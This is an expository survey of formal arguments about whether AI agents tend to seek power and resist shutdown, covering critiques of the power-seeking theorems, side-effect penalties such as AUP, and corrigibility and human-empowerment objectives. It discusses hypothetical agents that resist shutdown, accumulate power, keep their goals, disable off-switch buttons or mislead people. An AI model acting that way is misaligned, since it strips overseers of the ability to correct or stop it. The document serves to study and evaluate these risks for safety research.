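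He considered two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent might take everything it can to keep its options open. But an agent can value its options without valuing them above everything else, and getting rid of people can also close options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with, as Gallow had pointed out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). The second is that the agent seeks POWER, and that this is dangerous in itself. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want it in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

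Thorstad is right about the gap, which Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged, but he describes their shutdown result too narrowly. The result covers the orbit of every reward function, including one for washing windows, so it does not assume that the agent has a dangerous goal. An agent that resists shutdown so it can keep washing windows is already acting against the people who want it off. The result therefore bears directly on the pursuit claim for one instrumental goal, avoiding shutdown. How far the agent would go depends on what resisting requires, which a model with only one agent cannot represent.

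Christian Tarsney offered a partial answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argued that power need not be rivalrous. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggests, each of them can get any pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others lack the power to stop it. Tarsney left it to later research to determine when this makes disempowering others a convergent goal.

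### One vote for every goal

In the theorems, "most" means most members of an orbit, with each member counted equally. Designers and training processes do not choose among those reward functions with equal probability. Turner and colleagues conceded in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

The hallway example, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for shutdown and the two rooms, shows how much this matters. Suppose a designer is four times as likely to write each goal that ranks shutdown first as each other goal.

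| Rewards for shutdown, room A, room B | Best choice | Equal votes | Weighted by the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Shutdown | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Shutdown | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Room A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Room A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Room B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Room B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| **Probability that shutdown is best** | | **1/3** | **2/3** |

The environment and the orbit are the same in both columns, but the verdict is reversed. In general, if there are $k$ alternatives to shutdown, and each goal that ranks shutdown first is $w$ times as likely as each of the others, shutdown is best with probability

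$$\frac{w}{w+k}.$$

Staying on loses its majority once $w$ exceeds $k$, so the factor must exceed 2 with two rooms and 999 with 999 alternatives. A larger environment therefore makes the result harder to reverse, but a developer who deliberately trains for shutdown could still reverse it, because they are not choosing goals at random.

The theorems also cover probability distributions over goals, but this doesn't answer the objection, because they again count how many distributions favour staying on. Swapping shutdown with each of the two rooms in the designer's distribution gives two more distributions, and under each of these shutdown is best with a probability of only 1/6. The theorem holds because these two of the three distributions favour staying on, even though the designer's own distribution favours shutdown.

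A defender of the theorems can reply that the harmless members of an orbit may be hard to specify. As Thorstad notes, people who think alignment is difficult often argue that it is hard to find useful goals for which power has no value. A reward function that always ranks shutdown first is easy to write, but it would make the robot switch itself off at once. A designer who wants work done will put high rewards on outcomes that require the robot to stay on, so weighting the reward functions realistically could make the majority that favors staying on larger than it is in a simple count. The designer wants a goal that ranks work first until somebody asks the robot to stop, and shutdown first from then on.

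I think this reply is a good one, but it changes the argument.

 It now rests on what designers want and can specify, and the orbit has no information about either.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad's "motivational inertness" objection is that an agent whose values are already fixed acts on those values, and rearrangements of them play no part in its reasoning. In the example environment from the NeurIPS paper, he gave an agent a value of 3 for shutdown and at most 2 for anything else. The agent shuts down, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. If the eight values are shuffled among the eight states in every possible way, shutdown is the single best long-run outcome in 19% of cases.

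The rearrangements could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have had those values swapped if he had been raised by other parents. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

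The orbit model contains no learning, so it cannot be used to answer this question. Krakovna and Kramar address it most directly, by counting only the goals compatible with an agent's training. Thorstad responds to arguments of this kind that broad training is compatible with fewer goals. An agent trained on one simple game learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, but he thinks a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

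That exchange is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, because an agent can identify what people value without being motivated by it. Thorstad's analogy also starts from a person whose upbringing went well, and the dispute is about whether training will go as well.

### Dreamland

In another objection, Thorstad accepts the counting argument but replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most goals favour going there.

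Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the prediction is right, developers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. In that case, the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state also fails.

Adding Dreamland to the hallway illustrates the second possibility. With 98 dream states and two rooms, the best lasting outcome is in Dreamland for 98% of the ways to assign 100 different rewards. If the agent gives every dream state the same reward, Dreamland counts as one outcome among three and is best in only a third of the assignments.

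A defender could accept the second possibility and count only differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals. Most goals that people give machines concern the outside world, which is the same in every dream state but varies with the outcomes of staying active. Counting this way restores the prediction that agents avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, but it requires an assumption about the content of goals, and the theorems were supposed to work without one. Relative reachability had a similar problem, because the many possible orders of the pack of cards outweighed a vase.

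### What randomly drawn desires favour

Gallow started from the assumption most favourable to Bostrom, that nobody knows anything about the agent's desires. His agent, Sia, assigns a utility to every way the world could turn out. Each utility is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Sia then maximises expected utility.

In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, some can be likelier choices than others, and Gallow found a bias towards options that leave less to chance. If the numbers come from the same normal distribution, the spread of an option's possible expected utilities is proportional to

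$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that option $A$ leads to world $W$. A certain outcome has a spread of 1, while averaging over many uncertain outcomes pulls the expected utility towards the middle. An option with a wide spread is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

The bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. An option with one certain outcome, one with two equally likely outcomes and one with four would give exactly these figures. Gallow also proved that with $n$ options, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$. With three options, the minimum is 25%, so none can be chosen more than half the time.

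The bias towards keeping one's desires is larger. Suppose Sia will choose between $a$ and $b$, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. Gallow showed that she is more than 50% likely to keep her current desires, because she can then pick the better of two outcomes instead of being limited to one. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes come from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds.

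The same reasoning produces a bias towards options that allow more choices later. In a game that Gallow called Take or Wait, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, the first has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. The 2021 corollary gave the same proportions for shutdown and nine alternatives, so Gallow's method reproduces the theorem's result in the simplest case.

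He disagreed about what it implies, arguing that a bias towards having more choices later is not a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans start by playing, so if Sia picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. He also found no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, or towards cognitive enhancement, whose results may be especially hard to predict.

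Gallow also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if she is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

The weakest part of this model is its assumption that the value of each world is independent of the others. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. If similar worlds have similar values, the averaging that produced the bias against chance works differently. Gallow replied to critics of his assumptions by asking which distribution they would use instead. He also said that the biases he had identified can conflict. More plans pass through an action that leads to many later choices, but those plans leave more to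 chance. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a given case.

### How strongly power attracts

Tarsney wanted to keep what was right in the thesis while assuming less about the agent's goals. He described a position by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. His random agent has a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives complete indifference zero probability. He called a goal weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

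| A position has more power than another if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and more | Strict |
| It offers all the other's lotteries with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and more | Weak |
| It offers a relabelled copy with room to improve on each in every direction | Strict |

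The proof for "room to improve" starts with the best lottery available in the weaker position. In the stronger position, the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it does strictly better unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power might come close to giving an agent this advantage.

The objection about equal votes applies to the relabelled copies, which resemble those in the 2021 theorems and depend on treating all outcomes alike. It does not apply to the first two rows, because a position that offers everything another does is at least as good for every goal, however a designer weights the goals. For example, if an agent that stays on could always switch itself off later with exactly the same result, staying on would be at least as good under all six goals in the hallway, including the two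 that rank shutdown first.

However, real choices seldom have this form. An agent that stays on has disobeyed somebody or used up some time, and either may matter to its goal. Tarsney agreed that most choices close off some possibilities, but compared his results to theorems about free information. Information is never quite free, but it is still useful to reason about the case where it is.

He also proved that no ranking of all positions by power can be convergent, even in a combination of the weak and strict senses. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one to a probability of 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

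| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which of two positions gives more power depends on which kind of agent is more common. Agents that would accept any outcome but one want protection from that outcome, while those that would accept only one want a better chance of reaching it. POWER can rank any two positions because someone has first chosen a distribution of goals.

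This limits what the thesis can predict, but Tarsney argued that the limit matters less if an agent might gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent values its favourite outcome at 1 and a failed attempt to gain absolute power at 0. If it expects 0.4 without trying, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 40%. If it expects 0.95, it will try only if that chance is above 95%. Absolute power therefore attracts agents with poor alternatives and a good chance of success more than agents that are already doing well or have rivals who could stop them.

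Gallow had objected that if power means the cost-free ability to pursue one's ends, its value is as trivial as that of cost-free birthday candles. Tarsney answered that even his simplest results imply that an agent may accept costs or risks to gain power, which is not trivial. He also thought that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be enough to worry about, so an argument can matter without showing that power-seeking is likely. The argument would still have to show that the chance is anywhere near that high for agents with the goals that training produces, and Tarsney did not claim this.

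### Must an agent keep its goal?

A separate dispute concerns goal preservation, which Omohundro and Bostrom listed among the convergent goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argued in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent wants paperclips on Monday and gives up that goal on Tuesday. It will make fewer paperclips, but from then on it no longer has the goal, so it is not failing to take the means to anything it wants.

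The obvious reply looks at the decision on Monday. If the agent judges the whole future by its present values $V_0$, it chooses the plan that maximises

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. A plan that includes dropping the goal leads to fewer paperclips and scores worse, so the agent avoids it. The online discussion of the timing paper turned partly on whether having a final goal means caring about the future in this way. One participant used a broader definition, on which a final goal is simply one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

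Gallow's result about keeping desires depends on the assumption that Sia judges later outcomes by her present desires. The theorems about shutdown don't depend on this assumption, because the reward function never changes in the orbit model, and Tarsney likewise assumed agents that are certain their utilities will stay the same.

### Which claims the arguments affect

In the table, a dash means that the argument has little direct bearing on the claim.

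| Argument | Usefulness | Pursuit | Catastrophic pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on POWER (2021) | Support, if goals count equally | – | – |
| Results on optimal actions (2021) | – | Support for survival, if goals count equally and agents are optimal | – |
| Premise shifting | – | – | Weakens the inference from the theorems |
| Unequal votes and motivational inertness | Weaken the results on POWER | Weaken the results on optimal actions | Weaken any argument built on them |
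| Dreamland | Weakens counts based on states | Weakens counts based on states | – |
| Gallow's biases | – | Support for keeping desires and later choices, not for resources | Weak support at best |
| Tarsney's power relations | Support where one position clearly offers more | Support in the same cases | Support only if near-absolute power is within reach and the goals are harmful |
| Timing problem | – | Weakens goal preservation only | – |

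## 2022–2026: whether to limit the agent's power or protect people's

The definition of POWER gave researchers a way to re-examine AUP, whether or not most agents would seek power. AUP protects the agent's own abilities. In his thesis, Turner hoped this would keep the agent able to pursue the correct goal, but designers want to protect the people around it. From 2022 on, some researchers worked out when protecting the agent's abilities is enough to protect people, and others tried to protect people's abilities directly.

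### Four things a robot might do in a workshop

If a workshop robot breaks the only lathe, neither the robot nor the workers can make anything that requires one. The fall in the robot's attainable utility is then good evidence that people have lost something too.

Suppose the robot changes the code on the storeroom door and tells nobody. It can still go in and let workers in, so even goals that need a worker in the storeroom remain attainable. It could also change the code back in one step, so the change hardly affects its attainable utilities. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the workers can no longer get in without the robot.

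| What the robot does | Robot's options | People's options | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the only lathe | Fewer | Fewer | Yes |
| Changes the storeroom code | Almost the same | Fewer | Almost none |
| Tells a new worker the code | The same | More | None |
| Builds a ramp that it and a wheelchair user both need | More | More | Yes |

AUP gives the wrong answer in the second and fourth rows. Counting only losses would allow the ramp, but it would also let the robot escape a shutdown, as in the gridworld tests.

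### Acting before the goal is known

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, described a game in which people need the agent's abilities. A person knows the true reward function, and an assistant knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible ones. The assistant learns nothing more about the true function until some random time $t$, when the person announces it in full. From then on, the assistant follows an optimal policy for it. The paper compares the assistant before the announcement to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where they can quickly reach many likely customers.

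The assistant has to decide what to do while it waits. Turner and colleagues proved that its expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions and $s_i$ is the state after $i$ steps. The left-hand part is what the assistant earns by following its best guess up to the announcement. The right-hand part is how well it can pursue a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ afterwards. POWER appears because the average optimal value of a state is the average reward for being there plus γ/(1 − γ) times its POWER.

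If the person has the same probability $p$ of making the announcement at every step, the assistant can solve an ordinary MDP instead. One suitable reward function looks much like a side-effect penalty:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})-V_R(s_i)\right].$$

Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the assistant would be in after doing nothing for $i$ steps. If chance is involved, the state's value is an average over the possible states. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ serves as AUP's λ. It rises from about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1 to 1 when $p$ is 0.5, so an assistant that expects an early correction cares more about its options.

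Unlike in AUP, the baseline in this formula does not affect behaviour, because the assistant cannot change what would have happened if it had done nothing. The formula also does not take an absolute value, so it rewards the gains that AUP penalises.

If $\mathcal{D}$ treats all states alike, $\bar R$ is the same everywhere, and the assistant does best before the announcement by maximising POWER. Under this formal account of avoiding side effects, the assistant should therefore seek power. This is harmless within the game because the announcement arrives whatever the assistant has done, and the assistant then obeys, using all the power it has gathered to serve the true goal.

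Either condition can fail in a real workshop. Turner and colleagues warned that an agent sharing an environment with people may stop them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach easily. In the game, changing the storeroom code does little harm because the workers can always tell the robot to open the door. In a real workshop, they would stay locked out if the robot was out of earshot or ignored them.

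### Scoring AUP in the game

The experiments reused two of the earlier gridworlds: Options, which contains a crate, and Damage, which contains a pacing person. Turner and colleagues compared an AUP agent that had 20 random auxiliary goals with an agent that maximised the task reward. They assumed that a person would correct each agent after ten steps. They scored each agent by the reward it had earned by then under the true goal, plus the discounted value of the best it could do afterwards.

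| True goal | AUP's lead in Options | AUP's lead in Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of 1,000 draws | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Finish the task without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

AUP's large leads are unsurprising because the researchers designed it to pass these two tests. The last row is more informative because it shows that the agent loses little even when the true goal is the reverse of the expected one. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner if people turn out to want that.

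With random goals, AUP did better in 78% of draws in Options but only 49% in Damage, and Turner and colleagues did not know why. One possible reason is that bumping into a person removes few of the agent's own options, however badly it hurts the person. A score based on what the agent can do would then leave out most of the harm.

They also tried the AUP penalty without the absolute value and found that the agent behaved the same way before the correction. This result is hard to interpret, because the formula as printed rewards an agent for losing options, which should have encouraged it to push the crate into the corner. They did not derive AUP as a solution to the game, and wrote that choosing a baseline and a deviation measure was still more art than science.

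### AUP as one of five priorities

In the 2022 game the assistant obeys because the model's authors stipulated that it would. Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tried to build obedience into the objective. In the basic version, an assistant has one task it could carry out. It can disable the off-switch and act, ask a person for approval and wait, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

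1. Deference, which is +1 for asking first and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access, which penalises any change in the probability that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which is a version of AUP.
5. Usefulness at the task.

The assistant may not know what state the world is in, so the impact penalty uses its beliefs. Each auxiliary utility lies between 0 and 1. Let $m_i$ be the average of the $i$-th one over the states the assistant thinks possible now, weighted by their probabilities, and $m_i'$ the same average after its action and the person's reply. With $k$ auxiliary utilities, the penalty is

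$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|m_i-m_i'\right|.$$

For example, one of four auxiliary utilities might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the assistant's confidence that the switch works from 90% to 50% and doesn't change the other three averages, the penalty is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

These utilities score a state as it is, whereas AUP's Q-values measure what the agent could achieve from it. The penalty therefore counts a lost option only if the designer has written a utility for it. A utility for whether each worker can open the storeroom would detect the changed code, which AUP's random goals missed, but someone has to think of that utility beforehand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) moved further from the original method by replacing AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions for language-model agents.

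Nayebi proved that if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal assistant in a one-round game asks first, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero, pursuing the task only within those limits. For example, if usefulness on the task ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact penalty above zero is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the theorem's conditions. With a weight of 21 on impact, even the smallest penalty lowers the assistant's total score by 2.1, which is more than the 2 it could gain on the task.

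An assistant can satisfy all this and still do harm. In the paper's counterexample, carrying out the task is worth −2 to the overseer and switching off is worth −1. If the overseer approves everything, a perfectly obedient assistant carries out the task and the overseer gets −2. The proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer is vigilant, refusing whenever acting looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average.

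Helpful changes score poorly under this ranking. Suppose a worker wants the ramp and would approve it. If the ramp changes any auxiliary utility, the assistant loses more on impact than it can gain on the task, and the worker's approval doesn't cancel the penalty. When the assistant can choose among several actions, asking permission to do nothing scores higher than asking to build the ramp. The designer could choose auxiliary utilities that ramps don't affect, but would then have to know in advance which changes people will welcome.

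### Many rounds and a short horizon

Nayebi extended the guarantee to many rounds, with any subagent inheriting the same five utilities. This version also tracks lost control on a scale from 0 to 1. That is closer to measuring people's power, although the designer assigns the amount each action adds.

The guarantee holds only for a very short-sighted assistant. A single action can affect every later reward, so the proof requires the weights to leave a margin larger than the maximum total discounted change in those rewards. The paper concludes that the discount factor γ must be below 1/3 if the smallest impact penalty is 1, and lower still if the smallest penalty is less than 1. For less short-sighted assistants, it proposes clipping the rewards.

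The ordering of the weights makes the limit stricter. Let $\alpha_4$ be the weight on low impact. The three weights above it are all larger, so the four together exceed $4\alpha_4$. The paper's condition then requires at least

$$\alpha_4 > 8\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which means γ below 1/9. At that rate, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of its full amount. Clipping only the task reward would not help, because the inequality comes entirely from the safety terms.

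Real assistants also make errors in learning and planning. The theorem bounds the probability that these errors cause a failure, but the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, the bound for ten rounds is more than a billion times the bound for one, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful over a long task.

### Making people's power the objective

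In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) gave their robot the sole objective of increasing people's power over the long run. The robot considers a wide range of events that a person might want to bring about, such as being in a particular room at noon, rather than trying to guess what anyone currently wants.

For each such goal $g$, the robot estimates the probability $v_g$ that the person would achieve it. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes, other people's behaviour and the robot's own policy. With the settings used in the experiment, the person's power in bits is

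$$W=\log_2 X,\qquad X=\sum_g v_g^{\,2}.$$

Someone who can reliably reach any of four rooms has X = 4, which gives 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, X falls to 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives the robot a reason to make people's options reliable as well as to give them many options.

To combine people, the robot adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total low. If two people have two reliable options each, the total is 1. If the robot leaves one of them with only one reliable option, that person's 1/X becomes 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options the other person gains. The robot also applies an exponent slightly above 1 to the total, which discourages trading people's power at one time for their power at another.

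This measure gives sensible results in the workshop. If changing the storeroom code leaves a worker with three reachable rooms instead of four, 1/X rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the robot has a reason not to change the code. If the ramp gives a wheelchair user four rooms instead of two, 1/X falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the robot has a reason to build it. The robot's own gain from the ramp does not affect the score.

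Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the person's goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. AUP would give a robot no reason to do any of this. The test used one map and one simulated person, so it could not show how the robot would treat people whose interests conflict.

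### What a robot that empowers people might do

Heitzig and Potham worked out several harder cases by hand, and some of the resulting incentives are attractive. The robot models people as expecting the worst action it has not ruled out, so it gains by making commitments, such as labelling its buttons and then following the labels. It also asks for confirmation when people are prone to error. In a minimal model with a 10% error rate and a patient person, it asks twice before obeying.

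Other incentives are less welcome. For example, a robot might be given boxes of switches that each control some part of the world, with labels that people can read on fewer than half of them. The robot would hand over the switches people can use, keep the rest, and hurry on to the next box. It would end up with more power than the person it is helping, because the objective doesn't limit the robot's power.

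The robot may also divide resources unequally. If a share $m$ of the total gives a person $m^2$ bits of power, the robot gives everything to one person. It splits resources evenly if power grows in proportion to them or more slowly. The robot may also mislead people about each other. In one example, two people each do better by cooperating if they expect the other not to. If the robot makes both expect this, both cooperate, and their combined power is higher than if they had understood the situation.

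This objective also changes how the robot treats its off-switch. Heitzig and Potham gave the robot a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it could disable. In their example, X is 100 while the robot is helping, and the person presses each enabled button with a probability of 1% per step. The robot then leaves the pause button enabled but never enables the destroy button. If the person is ten times less likely to press the destroy button, the robot enables it only if X would still be about 92 or more without the robot. It disables both buttons if X would be about 1 or less without it. AUP's designers wanted an agent that accepts being switched off, but this robot accepts it only when people can manage nearly as well without it.

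Heitzig and Potham thought it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise people's total power. But the robot relies on its own estimate of that power, and the equations for the estimate can have more than one solution. The solution is unique in environments that never return to an earlier state, but even a two-state example with a passive robot has three solutions, based on estimates of how well the person will choose that range from pessimistic to optimistic.

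The robot's model of people could also be wrong. If the robot underestimated what people could do without it, it would have a reason to disable both of its buttons. Heitzig and Potham warned that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, and called for independent researchers to attack the whole approach.
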